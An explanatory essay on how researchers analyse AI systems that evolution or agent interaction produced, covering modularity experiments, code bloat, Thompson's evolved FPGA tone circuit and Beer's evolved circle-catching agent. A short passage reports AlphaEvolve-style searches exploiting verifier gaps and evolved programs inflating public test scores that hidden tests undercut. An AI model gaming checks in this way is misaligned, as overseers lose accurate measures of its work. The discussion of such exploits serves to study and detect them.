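# Understanding Evolved and Cultured AI Systems That Nobody Designed

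## Why a system nobody designed is hard to explain

Evolved AI systems are circuits, programs and neural networks produced by evolutionary search, which varies candidates at random and keeps those that do better. Cultured AI systems are groups of AI agents whose habits, codes or shared texts developed through the agents' interactions. In both cases, people set up the task, the scoring and the channels through which agents communicate, but nobody designs the result. The engineers who ran the process may have a complete copy of the system and still not know how it works, so they have to study it afterwards, as a biologist studies an animal.

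### How an evolutionary search works

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand stories from researchers who evolve things in computers. It traces all evolution to replication, variation and selection, none of which needs DNA. In a computer, replication means copying a genome, the string of settings or instructions from which the search builds each candidate. Variation means changing some elements of the copy at random. Selection usually works through fitness, a score that the experimenter defines. For a walking robot, fitness might be the distance it covers before it falls. Some experiments have no score. Instead, programs compete for memory and processor time, and those that copy themselves persist.

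In a toy example of this cycle, the genome is five bits long and its fitness is the number of neighbouring pairs that differ, so the best possible score is 4. The search starts with three random strings. 00000 scores 0, while 00110 and 11101 score 2 each. Selection discards 00000. To replace it, the search copies 00110 and flips one bit at random. If it flips the first bit, the result is 10110, which scores 3. That completes one generation. Real searches run for thousands of generations, on genomes that may encode an entire neural network.

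Even the toy search can end at different strings. Starting from 10110, flipping the fourth bit and then the fifth leads through 10100 to 10101, which scores 4. Flipping the third, second and first bits instead leads through 10010 and 11010 to 01010, which also scores 4 but differs from 10101 at every position. The strings in between all score 3, so a search that accepts ties can pass through them. Anyone can work out the winning pattern in this example from the scoring rule, but when a network of several hundred connections is scored on walking distance, we can infer almost nothing from the rule about what structure will score well.

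### Degrees of design

A person wrote every step of an engineered program and can usually give the reason for it. In a gradient-trained network, people choose the layout, but a training procedure, not a person, sets the strength of each connection by following the slope of an error measure. Still, *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) describes how people have traditionally designed the training environment, the layout and the learning algorithm by hand, so an investigator can take these as known.

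People have less of this remaining knowledge about evolved and cultured systems, because a search or an interaction also produced the layout, the learning rule or the rules of social conduct. *Born to Learn* (Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi, 2017) reviews one family of these systems, networks in which an evolutionary search sets part of the design and the connections keep changing as the network acts. Evolution across generations and learning within a lifetime both shape the result, and the review lists understanding how they interact among the field's open problems.

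These degrees of design overlap. In many current searches, a language model trained by gradient descent writes the variations of a program, and only the loop around the model is evolutionary.

Where agents interact, their behaviours, codes or texts change through cultural evolution, as agents copy, alter and selectively keep what others produced. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines culture as information that can affect behaviour and that individuals acquire from others through social transmission. Like genetic evolution, cultural evolution involves variation, transmission and selection, though information is often lost between individuals and some traits spread by chance. Researchers still dispute how far the analogy holds. The paper is mostly about machines that alter human culture. Its best-measured example is the game of Go, where the quality of professional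 play barely changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly after the program AlphaGo beat a world champion. A cultured AI system is a narrower case, in which the agents that do the copying are themselves AI systems and the thing to explain is a convention, a code or a body of texts that no single agent produced.

### What stands in the way

People normally explain a machine by functional decomposition, which means dividing it into parts with separate roles and showing how those parts interact. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate the computations inside neural networks into algorithms a person can follow, relies on the same approach. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the field's working premise that a network's internal components take on specific roles during training. Engineers build such parts into the programs they write, but nothing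 in a search that scores only results favours them.

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether evolved networks would divide up a task that can be split into two independent parts. Each network received eight inputs, representing an eight-pixel retina, and had to answer whether certain patterns appeared on both the left half and the right half. A human engineer would build one detector for each half and then combine their answers. The experimenters ran 100 trials of 25,000 generations each. In 50 trials they selected only for correct answers, and in the other 50 they also penalised connections. They then split each finished network into its two most self-contained groups of nodes and checked whether the left and right inputs fell into different groups. This happened in 56 per cent of the trials with the penalty and in none of the trials without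 it. A pair of nodes that answered the two half-questions perfectly appeared in 39 per cent of the networks evolved with the penalty and in none of the others.

The median tangled network answered 98 per cent of the 256 possible patterns correctly. When Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity, they found both tangled and modular networks that performed perfectly, which helps explain why a search for performance doesn't tend to produce separate parts. When the task changed from reporting a pattern on both sides to reporting one on either side, networks evolved with the connection cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for those evolved without it.

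*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) extends the result to modules nested within modules. Without a connection cost, networks did not evolve a hierarchy even when the task had one. So whether evolved networks have clean parts depends on what the search rewards. The retina test can also miss modules, because it checks only for the division an engineer would have made, and a network may divide the work differently. *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017) describes robot controllers, evolved for tasks such as garbage collection, that split into modules an outside designer would not expect and performed better than controllers divided by hand.

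Evolved systems also accumulate parts that do nothing, because selection removes what lowers fitness but can leave what doesn't affect it. In genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs, researchers call this bloat. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) describes the same problem in searches where a language model writes the code. Redundant or non-functional logic builds up and makes the result harder to interpret. Van Stein and Kotthoff (2025) found in *Code Evolution Graphs* that code tends to grow more complex under repeated prompting, and that this sometimes hurts performance.

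*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements, from 121 such searches on 16 tasks. About 30 per cent of the lines that the language models added were identical, byte for byte, to lines deleted earlier in the same run. Programs for mathematical problems grew to a median of 1.33 times their starting length, while programs for coding contests, which started long, stayed about the same size. An investigator therefore cannot infer that a part of an evolved program has a function just because it is there.

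A search can also succeed by using features that nobody meant it to use. Lehman and colleagues compare evolution to a genie who grants wishes literally, and one of their four groups of stories covers searches that exploited software or hardware bugs unknown to the experimenters. More recently, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and an automatic verifier scores them. For instance, when a mathematical condition had to hold everywhere, a verifier might check only a discrete approximation of it, and the search could exploit the gap.

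Hidden tests can expose some of this. Pelleriti and colleagues used private test cases to rescore the winning programs on one contest problem. One search framework had gained 1,606 rating points, while another had lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up. Such a system is hard to explain because the cause of its success may lie outside what the person explaining it had thought of as the system. The cause may be a bug, a gap in the tests or, for one evolved circuit of the 1990s, physical properties of the chip that a circuit diagram leaves out.

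Finally, as with the bit strings, repeated runs reach different solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) shows this for networks with feedback connections, which can carry information forward in time. Training on one task with one error measure produced several different internal structures, depending on the starting values, and the paper warns that studying a single run can lead to over-specific conclusions. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found a more manageable situation, in which the variety of behaviour came down to a handful of distinct mechanisms. Both papers deal with gradient-trained networks, so the difficulty is not limited to evolution. But the networks within each experiment at least share a layout. If a search sets the layout too, two runs may not even have a common diagram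 for comparing them.

### Uphill analysis and downhill invention

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described part of this difficulty in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. His vehicles are imaginary machines with a few sensors wired to motors. If the wires are crossed, or a sensor slows a motor instead of speeding it up, the vehicle behaves in ways that onlookers readily call fear, aggression or love. From this he drew his "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". *Emergent complexity* (Chialvo, 2008) explains that it is easy to build a device that behaves in a certain way but hard to guess a device's inner structure from its behaviour. Braitenberg's reason was that invention resembles deduction, which follows a straight path, while analysis resembles induction, which requires a search for one.

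Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007) reproduces a passage in which Braitenberg argues that nobody can determine a hidden mechanism exactly without looking inside, because many different mechanisms produce identical behaviour. He adds that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity. The lab had students test this with three simulated robots. All three ran the same simple program, which turned them towards light, and two carried light bulbs on their backs. Students asked three acquaintances to describe what the robots were doing, and noted whether these observers imagined more elaborate controls than the robots had.

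In *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, a review of the book, Shalizi finds the law encouraging, because if analysis is harder than design, natural mechanisms may not be as hopelessly complicated as they look. The law is less encouraging for evolved systems. Someone who wires a vehicle by hand knows afterwards why it works, but nobody gains that knowledge by running an evolutionary search. An investigator can read every connection in a simulated network and still not know what the connections are for.

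An evolutionary search can leave a record of how a system developed. In Technion's *Neurally Driven Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, a student project inspired by Braitenberg's law, the algorithm labelled each part of a network with the generation in which it first appeared. The students looked for generations in which fitness jumped, compared the networks before and after, and treated older parts as more likely to matter. They used this to cut down a network that steered a vehicle past a "refuelling" light to its target, removing parts until they completely understood its behaviour. The vehicle was small, with five sensors, and the link between a part's age and its importance was an assumption.

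### Clune's argument about AI-generating algorithms

In a 2019 essay, Clune considers what would happen if people pursued this way of making systems all the way to general AI, by which he means AI at least as smart as humans. He contrasts a manual path, where researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then combine them, with an AI-generating algorithm that learns the system's layout and learning algorithm and also generates its training environments. He stresses that such an algorithm need not be evolutionary, since gradient methods could also drive it. He favours investing in this second approach. His main precedent is computer vision, where researchers spent years designing feature detectors by hand before learned ones displaced them from about 2012.

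Clune argues partly against his own proposal on safety grounds. He expects that someone who builds an AI piece by piece would probably understand relatively more about what each module learns and why, while an AI-generating algorithm would be more likely to yield "a very large black box". He also thinks the resulting AI's values would be harder to control and its arrival harder to foresee. But ordinary networks were already very hard to understand in 2019, when they were tiny compared with what he thought general AI would require, and larger ones might be so opaque that any extra opacity would make no difference. He adds that people may well come to understand such systems eventually, but safety depends on whether they do so at about the time they first build very powerful ones.

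Both halves of the argument are forecasts. The first, if right, would make the choice of method a safety decision, while the second would mean that opacity is no reason to prefer either method. The retina experiment is hard to reconcile with any simple version of the first half, because the tangled and the divided networks both came from evolutionary search and differed only in what the search penalised. Researchers can test whether evolved networks are harder to read than trained ones, and some have done so with networks that draw pictures.

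Clune also saw a reason to want such systems. He expected different runs to produce different kinds of intelligence, each perhaps with "entire alien histories and cultures" from which people could learn, much as travel teaches people about their home town. An anthropologist doing fieldwork also studies a society that she did not make and that has no designer to consult, and she has to separate what its members do from what she expected. Investigators of an AI society have advantages she lacks, such as complete logs and the ability to rerun the society from the start. Today's societies of language-model agents are also less alien than the ones Clune imagined, because their members learned from human text. That makes them easier to talk to and perhaps easier to misread, which is one reason some investigators have borrowed fieldwork methods.

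### What counts as an explanation

Fitting the observed behaviour is only weak evidence that an explanation is right, because many mechanisms would fit that behaviour equally well. A good explanation must also predict what the system does in conditions that nobody had tried when the explanation was formed, and what happens when somebody changes the system.

The first demand matters because systems that agree on familiar cases can differ on others. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, networks that had all learned the same task behaved differently on trials beyond the range of their training, and the differences pointed to different internal mechanisms. The second demand matches Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's distinction between methods that only observe a network and methods that alter it to find causes. Pelleriti and colleagues apply it to evolved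 programs, testing whether a program's high score comes from a new algorithm or from better-tuned constants. They take an earlier program from the same run, keep its structure, and let an automatic optimiser try 24 settings of its numerical constants. If the earlier program then matches the later one's score, tuning explains the improvement.

Neither demand requires the system to have tidy parts. A description of how the whole network moves from state to state can meet both demands where functional decomposition fails. Braitenberg's vehicles show why "it likes light" doesn't meet them. That explanation and "each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side" both predict that a vehicle will approach a lamp, but only the second predicts that cutting the wire from the left sensor leaves the vehicle able to turn only right.

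## An evolved circuit that tells two tones apart

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit can be changed after manufacture by loading new settings into its memory. Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the first experiment in which an evolutionary search chose those settings and scored each candidate by running it on the real chip. He did this work at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. The resulting circuit could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, but at first nobody knew how. A follow-up analysis in 1999 explained most of its operation, but not the physical effect that the rest depends on.

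### The chip and the task

Thompson used a Xilinx XC6216, a chip with a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each linked to its four neighbours. A cell can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND or OR. It can also act as a multiplexer, a switch that uses one input to choose which of two others to pass on. While doing either, it can let a neighbour's signal run straight through to the other side. The search controlled only a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, with one fixed input and one fixed output. Each genome had 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, which determined what the cell computed and where its signals came from.

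The tones were square waves, which jump between a high and a low voltage. Ideally, the output would be a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 volts for the other. Telling the tones apart is easy for an engineer who has a clock, a signal that ticks at a regular rate, or external components that can filter the input. Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task couldn't be done that way. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a millisecond, so the search had to find a circuit that could measure times far longer than any cell's reaction time.

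Without a clock, the chip was also no longer a digital machine in the usual sense. A logic gate is a group of transistors whose voltage varies continuously. Engineers can treat that voltage as a 0 or a 1 because they follow design rules. The main rule is that feedback loops may act only at set moments, which gives every gate time to settle before its inputs change again. Thompson imposed no such rule, so the search could use anything the transistors did, including behaviour that a digital designer would work to prevent.

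### The search

Each generation had 50 candidates. To score one, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. A separate device called an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. The fitness was then:

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

The score rises with the difference between the average outputs for the two tones, whichever is higher. Thompson chose the nearly equal constants k₁ and k₂ so that a circuit that wired its input straight to its output would score zero. Without this correction, tiny differences in how the integrator handled the two tones gave these useless circuits a small score, and the search got stuck on them. Earlier experiments had also failed when the score recorded only whether the output counted as a 0 or a 1, because such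 a score didn't reward very small improvements.

The best candidate passed unchanged into the next generation. The program filled the other 49 places with offspring of parents it picked at random, with better odds for higher-ranked candidates. Offspring often combined two parents' genomes, and they averaged 2.7 random bit changes each.

No circuit in the first generation could do any part of the task. The best one put out 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 1,100 it stayed almost perfectly at 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the 10 kHz one. This half-solution then gave way to circuits with waveforms that Thompson thought would look "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. At some point the output also reversed, becoming low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation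 4,100, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 for analysis. The run took two to three weeks, at about five seconds per candidate.

### Finding the cells that matter

Thompson began by pruning the circuit diagram. He traced every path of wires and cells that could lead to the output and dropped everything else, which left about half of the cells and wires. As a precaution, he kept even the inputs that a cell's logical function ignored, because nobody knew exactly how these cells behaved in feedback loops without a clock.

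He then clamped cells, fixing their outputs at a constant 0 or 1, much as later investigators would knock out units in a neural network. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it and measured the circuit's fitness again. It released the cell if fitness dropped and otherwise left it clamped, then tried another. It gradually found a large set of cells that it could clamp all at once without lowering fitness.

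Clamping any one of several cells in the top-left corner lowered fitness by less than the program could detect, even with longer tests than the search had used, but clamping all of them lowered it noticeably. Thompson had to judge these cells by eye, watching an oscilloscope for several minutes to see whether a new clamp caused occasional spikes, so the number of cells found to matter depends partly on how long someone watches.

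Thirty-two cells remained. In his diagram of them, Thompson shaded grey a few that had no connected path to the output. He had already pruned these from the diagram, but clamping them still made the circuit worse, to very different degrees. Clamping a grey cell in the top-left corner had only a small effect, adding unwanted pulses or a slight delay when the tone changed. Clamping the one at the bottom right badly degraded the circuit, even though no other cell used its result. Two active signals did pass through that cell on their way elsewhere. Thompson suggested that the grey cells might influence their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

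### Dependence on temperature and location

Thompson also tested the circuit outside the conditions in which it had evolved. At about 31°C, near the middle of the temperature range during the search, the output was steady at 5 volts for every frequency above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for every frequency below 1.6 kHz. Between those frequencies, it flickered between the two voltages, spending more time at 0 as the frequency fell. Both training tones were well inside the steady ranges.

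Thompson then heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Both changes shifted the boundary between "high" and "low" tones. At 43°C the output for the faster tone occasionally dropped out briefly, and at 23.5°C the output for the slower tone sometimes jumped up. Lehman and colleagues, retelling the experiment, say the circuit worked only at the specific temperatures in the lab, but Thompson found that it worked perfectly across the 10-degree range it was exposed to during evolution and deteriorated gradually outside that range. A purely digital circuit usually shows no change until it gets too hot or cold, then fails abruptly.

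The circuit also depended on its position on the chip, and its fitness fell by about 7 per cent when Thompson loaded it into a different corner. But another member of the final population did almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored full performance. Thompson proposed evolving future circuits on about ten chips at once, from different batches and at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that no circuit could succeed by relying on the quirks of a single chip.

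### Tactics for an unfamiliar circuit

These tests showed that physical details mattered without showing what they did. The investigators who returned to the circuit in 1999 expected that watching it in normal use would reveal mostly what the task demands, because that is what the search selected for. They listed eight ways to learn more:

- Probe internal signals, or change the conditions by altering the inputs, temperature or supply voltage, or by disabling parts. Probing can itself disturb the circuit or stop it working.
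- Use mathematics and standard electronics theory, which may work on one part of a circuit even if the whole is intractable.
- Simulate the circuit. If the simulation fails, the circuit may depend on hardware details that the simulator leaves out.
- Rebuild it from other components, which makes internal signals easier to reach.
- Measure its power consumption, because chips of this type draw power mainly when their voltages change.
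- Pick up radio emissions from fast-changing signals with a tuned receiver.
- Go back to an early ancestor, in which the mechanism may be plainer because evolution hasn't yet refined it.
- Compare the circuit with slightly different successful relatives from the same population.

None of these tactics relies on functional decomposition, which the investigators warned may fail for an evolved system. They recommended asking narrower questions that have answers, instead of asking how the circuit "works". They cared most about whether the circuit would keep working. A five-second fitness test can't answer this, because even a simple system with feedback can behave normally for a long time and then change abruptly, with no outside cause.

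### A circuit that goes quiet

As the investigators slowly swept the input from 1 kHz to 10 kHz, the output switched only between fully high and fully low, which suggested that at least part of the circuit might be acting digitally. They provisionally treated every cell as an ordinary logic gate and redrew the whole configuration as a logic diagram, which they split into three parts, A, B and C.

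The diagram contained several feedback loops of the kind that digital designers avoid, so it could not be a complete description. But in many of its gates, one input can make the others irrelevant. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever its other inputs are. When the circuit's input goes high, a cascade of such gates breaks every loop in parts A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in both parts settle at fixed values, and they stay there until the input drops. Part C, which supplies the output, is a loop built around a multiplexer. While the input is high, this loop feeds its own value back to itself and so tends to hold it.

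The investigators next found that the output changed only immediately after the input fell. They also tried single pulses, which the circuit had never received during evolution. A short pulse sent the output high, and further short pulses left it there. One long pulse brought it back down. The circuit was therefore measuring the length of the high part of each cycle, which lasts 500 microseconds (millionths of a second) for a 1 kHz tone and 50 microseconds for a 10 kHz tone. The output reached the right value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

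This was very hard to explain. According to the logic diagram, nothing in the circuit switches for more than 99.9 per cent of the pulse, whichever tone is playing. Yet the circuit's behaviour just after the pulse depends on how long the pulse lasted. Either the circuit had some activity that the diagram didn't show, or something in the chip other than a switching gate was timing the pulse.

Much of the remaining work went into looking for hidden activity. Power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. The investigators also routed internal signals, one at a time, to a pin where they could measure them. This sometimes changed or destroyed the behaviour, but they observed at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit was still working, and saw no activity during a pulse. Glitches too brief to show up at the pin could still have been circulating in the loops,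 so the investigators designed a "glitch-catcher" from two of the chip's cells, which would change state if a glitch passed. A glitch strong enough to keep circulating for tens of microseconds should have triggered it, but it detected nothing in any loop. Each method could have missed something, but for activity to escape all three, each would have had to fail in a different way.

The investigators then tried to reproduce the circuit outside the FPGA. A digital simulation never did the task, even when they varied the time delays and the parasitic capacitances, which are the unintended capacities of a chip's parts to hold small amounts of charge. The simulated loops also went static within a few tens of nanoseconds. A physical copy, built from separate multiplexer chips with similar relative delays, didn't work either, and it showed no activity during the pulse. The simulation might have failed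 only because some delays were wrong, but the two failures together suggested that the circuit relied on some property of the FPGA that neither version had.

### The first ancestor that responded to frequency

The investigators' most helpful clue was the earliest circuit in the search record whose output depended at all on the input frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse, then oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. These oscillations were stable and long-lasting. The circuit's immediate predecessor also oscillated, but always at the slower rate.

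The two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations had changed only details such as where a cell took an input that its function ignored. The feedback loops were the same, which was further evidence against circulating glitches. The ability to measure a pulse had therefore first appeared through a change that did not affect the circuit's logic.

The investigators found similar oscillations inside part A of the final circuit. When the input falls, part A can change state again and starts to oscillate in one of two ways. Parts B and C set the output high or low based on how these oscillations differ in roughly the first 100 nanoseconds. Part C then holds that value while the rest of the circuit keeps oscillating. The investigators could reproduce this stage in simulation, but only if they supplied the difference in part A's starting state themselves.

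The timing of the signals from A to B and C was critical. Every grey cell lies next to the route of one of these signals or forms part of it. When the investigators altered the signals' delays in simulation, they saw effects similar to those of clamping the grey cells on the chip. So the grey cells probably fine-tune a few sensitive delays. Because the investigators changed the delays directly, the simulation doesn't show how a neighbouring cell physically speeds up or slows down a signal.

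They also concluded that the circuit was highly unlikely to misbehave suddenly after working normally for a long time. Every time the input goes high, the gates in parts A and B reset to the same static state, so no pattern of switching can build up there from one cycle to the next. This doesn't rule out gradual drift from heat or ageing. There is also some doubt about whatever stores the pulse length, because it operates while the gates are static and the reset may not clear it.

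The investigators could not identify what stores the pulse length. The state in which part A starts to oscillate depends on how long the pulse lasted, so some physical quantity must change during the pulse even though no gate switches. They ruled out circuit activity, the circuit's own heat, and metastability, in which a component hovers between 0 and 1 before settling. They guessed that an unknown parasitic capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but said they couldn't be sure.

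### The story about magnetism

Popular accounts of this experiment usually present the grey cells as the mystery. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) says that five disconnected cells most likely acted through "magnetic flux", and that the chip could no longer tell the tones apart when Thompson disabled any one of them. It also gives the number of working cells as 37, but Thompson counted 32.

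The second claim contradicts Thompson's results, since clamping some of the grey cells had only a small effect. The first may be a garbled version of his early suggestion of electromagnetic coupling, but he thought the power-supply wiring was an equally possible route, and the later analysis points to signal delays. Nobody showed that magnetism was involved. More importantly, the grey cells are one of the better-understood parts of the circuit, while the effect that nobody could identify is the one that sets part A's starting state.

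Even careful retellings simplify how Thompson found the grey cells. Lehman and colleagues write that he disabled the disconnected elements, assuming they would have no effect. In his own account, he found their effect through the clamping search, which tested cells individually and did not rely on that assumption.

### Repetitions on newer chips

For about two decades, few researchers could attempt anything similar, because Xilinx stopped making this series of chips and manufacturers kept secret what each configuration bit did in their newer chips. That changed in 2015, when reverse engineers documented the configuration format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA.

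Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used this chip to evolve two simpler kinds of circuit without a clock. One had to vary its output voltage as much as possible. The other, an oscillator, had to produce pulses at a set rate, a task Thompson had also tried. The oscillator reached the maximum score within 100 generations, but its rate varied by as much as 100 pulses per second when the team sampled it over time. They were still working on the tone task when they published.

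Whitley and colleagues' tests on other chips show that an evolved circuit can depend on its particular chip much more than a designed circuit does. Their simple hand-designed oscillator ran at between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz on four chips of the same model, a spread of about 6 per cent. When they loaded the evolved oscillator onto three chips other than its own, two gave no output and the third ran at about 30 kHz, far from the original frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the evolved oscillator's frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped, and the oscillator recovered as the chip cooled. The team did not establish the physical causes. Their open-source software, *BitstreamEvolution*, lets other people run such experiments on an iCE40. It can score circuits on pulse rate and voltage variation, but not on telling tones apart.

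The tone task itself succeeded a year later. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports a working tone discriminator on an iCE40, which the researchers evolved by mapping the layout of Thompson's chip onto the newer one. Their system could also reconfigure the chip more than 130 times as often as previous approaches. This shows that the original result was not peculiar to one discontinued product, though the new circuit may not measure time the way the old one did, since a search on different hardware could easily find a different effect to use.

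Nobody appears to have identified the missing mechanism since 1999. The closest thing to new evidence comes from a different kind of chip. Garvie, Flascher and colleagues, including Thompson, evolved circuits on an array of 256 configurable transistors to steer a robot and recognise spoken words (*Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, 2020). They analysed the robot controllers by simplifying them. When a simplified version behaved differently from the original, they took this as indirect evidence that the original relied on subtle dynamics lost in the simplification.

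During the word-recognition runs, the fitness of the whole population sometimes collapsed suddenly. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that some circuits depended on charge that had built up in parasitic capacitances over repeated tests. These circuits would have spread through the population until the search tried a new variant that discharged the chip, causing them all to perform badly. After the researchers began loading random configurations between tests, every solution they found kept its fitness over long evaluations.

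So evolved circuits can probably use stray charge as a kind of memory, which makes the 1999 guess more plausible. But Garvie and colleagues inferred the charge from the behaviour rather than measuring it, and the charge lasted from one test to the next, far longer than the 50 to 500 microseconds that matter in the tone circuit. To settle the question, somebody would need to measure the effect on an XC6216, preferably the one Thompson used, because the circuit worked less well on others.

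## An evolved agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

Thompson's circuit was never fully explained because something in the chip went unmeasured. In a simulated system, an investigator can read every quantity at every moment. In 2003 Randall Beer, of Case Western Reserve University, used this advantage to explain an evolved agent that catches falling circles and moves away from falling diamonds. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* describes how the agent, its network and the falling object change together over time. Beer says very little in it about what any part of the network stands for, and he found no part that stood for a circle.

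### The agent and its task

The agent is a disc 30 units across that can only move left and right. Objects fall towards it at a constant speed, starting up to 50 units to either side. Circles are 30 units wide. Diamonds are squares with 30-unit sides, standing on one corner, so they are about 42.4 units wide. The agent senses objects with seven rays that fan upwards over an angle of 30 degrees. When an object crosses a ray, the sensory neuron for that ray receives an input, which is stronger the nearer the object is.

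The seven sensory neurons feed five inner neurons, or interneurons, which also connect to one another and to themselves. The interneurons feed two motor neurons, which push the agent in opposite directions. The left half of the network mirrors the right half. Each neuron obeys this equation:

τᵢ · dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ · σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

- sᵢ is the state of neuron i, and dsᵢ/dt is the rate at which that state changes.
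- τᵢ is the neuron's time constant. The larger it is, the more slowly the neuron responds.
- wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. The sum Σⱼ runs over every neuron j that connects to i.
- θⱼ is a bias, which sets how easily neuron j turns on, and gⱼ is a gain, which sets how sharply it does so.
- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the neuron's output.
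- Iᵢ is the input from a ray, which is zero for every neuron that isn't sensory.

With no input, the term −sᵢ pulls the neuron's state back towards zero. The agent's speed is five times the difference between the outputs of the two motor neurons.

An evolutionary search set the connection strengths, biases, time constants and gain. Each candidate faced 24 trials with evenly spaced starting positions. Its fitness was higher the closer it ended to the circles and the further from the diamonds. Beer ran 14 searches with small variations, and seven produced agents that scored above 90 per cent. The best agent scored 99.83 per cent on its 24 trials after 80 generations, and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 trials with random starting positions.

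Some of the agent's failures are easy to understand. It catches a diamond that starts exactly overhead because the agent and its surroundings are then symmetrical, so nothing makes it move to one side. It also misses circles that start in two bands between the positions used in the 24 trials.

### State space, attractors and bifurcations

Imagine a marble rolling through thick syrup over hilly ground. Its state space is the set of all positions it could occupy. The bottom of a valley is an attractor, because a marble released anywhere nearby ends up there. If the ground slowly warps until one valley becomes two, marbles that would have settled together may now settle far apart. This kind of change in the attractors is called a bifurcation.

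The agent's state space has 16 dimensions, one for the state of each of the 14 neurons and two for the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. If somebody holds an object still, the network settles into an attractor, like a marble rolling to the bottom of a valley. In a normal trial the object falls and the agent moves, so the inputs keep changing. This changes the attractors, and the network seldom reaches one. The agent's behaviour depends on what state the network has reached when the attractors change, and most of Beer's explanation is about this.

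### What the agent responds to

Beer began with the kind of experiments a psychologist might run on an animal. The agent first moves underneath any object, then scans it by swinging back and forth. If the object is a circle, the swings shrink until the agent is directly below it. If it is a diamond, the agent pauses where it would have turned back for the second time, then moves further away. The scanning probably helps because the agent's seven rays give a very coarse picture, in which the two shapes look almost the same when the object has just started to fall.

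He then tested shapes between a circle and a diamond, which the agent had never encountered during evolution. As the shape became more like a diamond, the agent switched from catching to avoiding about 30 per cent of the way along. Unexpectedly, it began catching again at around 85 per cent, but it avoided true diamonds.

The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the two differ only at the corners. To find out which features mattered, Beer tested all eight combinations of the three corners the agent can see. A single corner on the left or right was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while the corner pointing down at it made very little difference. This suggested that the agent was responding to width. Tests with lines, wedges, ellipses and diamonds of various widths supported this. The agent caught objects up to about 33 units wide and avoided most wider ones, though it caught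 some at about 40.

Beer also swapped the object for the other shape partway through its fall to find out when the agent became committed to catching or avoiding. The agent's commitment came and went instead of being settled at a single moment. With a circle, for example, the agent was largely committed during the first scan, uncommitted during later scans, and committed again each time it reversed direction. The outcome became stable only near the end of the movement. Beer concluded that it makes little sense to speak of a decision that comes before the behaviour expressing it.

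### The whole system, the interaction and the neurons

Beer first treated the agent and the object as one system with 16 dimensions. He tried plotting various combinations of three and found that the object's two coordinates and the output of one interneuron gave the clearest picture. The paths from the 24 trials formed two bundles, one for objects starting on each side, which twisted around each other as the agent scanned. For circles, the bundles crossed three times and merged at the midline on their fourth meeting, and the agent caught the circle. As objects got wider, the bundles unwound. At first they missed each other where they would have met a fourth time, so the agent avoided the object. At greater widths they merged at the third crossing, which explained why the agent unexpectedly began catching objects again.

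If that was right, even wider objects should make the bundles merge at the second crossing and then at the first. Beer predicted two more ranges of width at which the agent would catch diamonds, and he found both, one from about 47.7 to 54.5 units and the other starting at around 59. All of these diamonds were wider than any object the agent had encountered during its evolution.

This describes the twisting without explaining what causes it. For his second level of analysis, Beer separated the agent from its environment. He imagined an object frozen at each position it could occupy and calculated the speed at which the agent would eventually settle. The resulting map has regions where the agent would move towards the object, move away from it or stand still. Width matters to the agent because the boundaries between these regions lie where the object just touches a ray, so a wider object shifts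 them upwards and enlarges the regions of avoidance.

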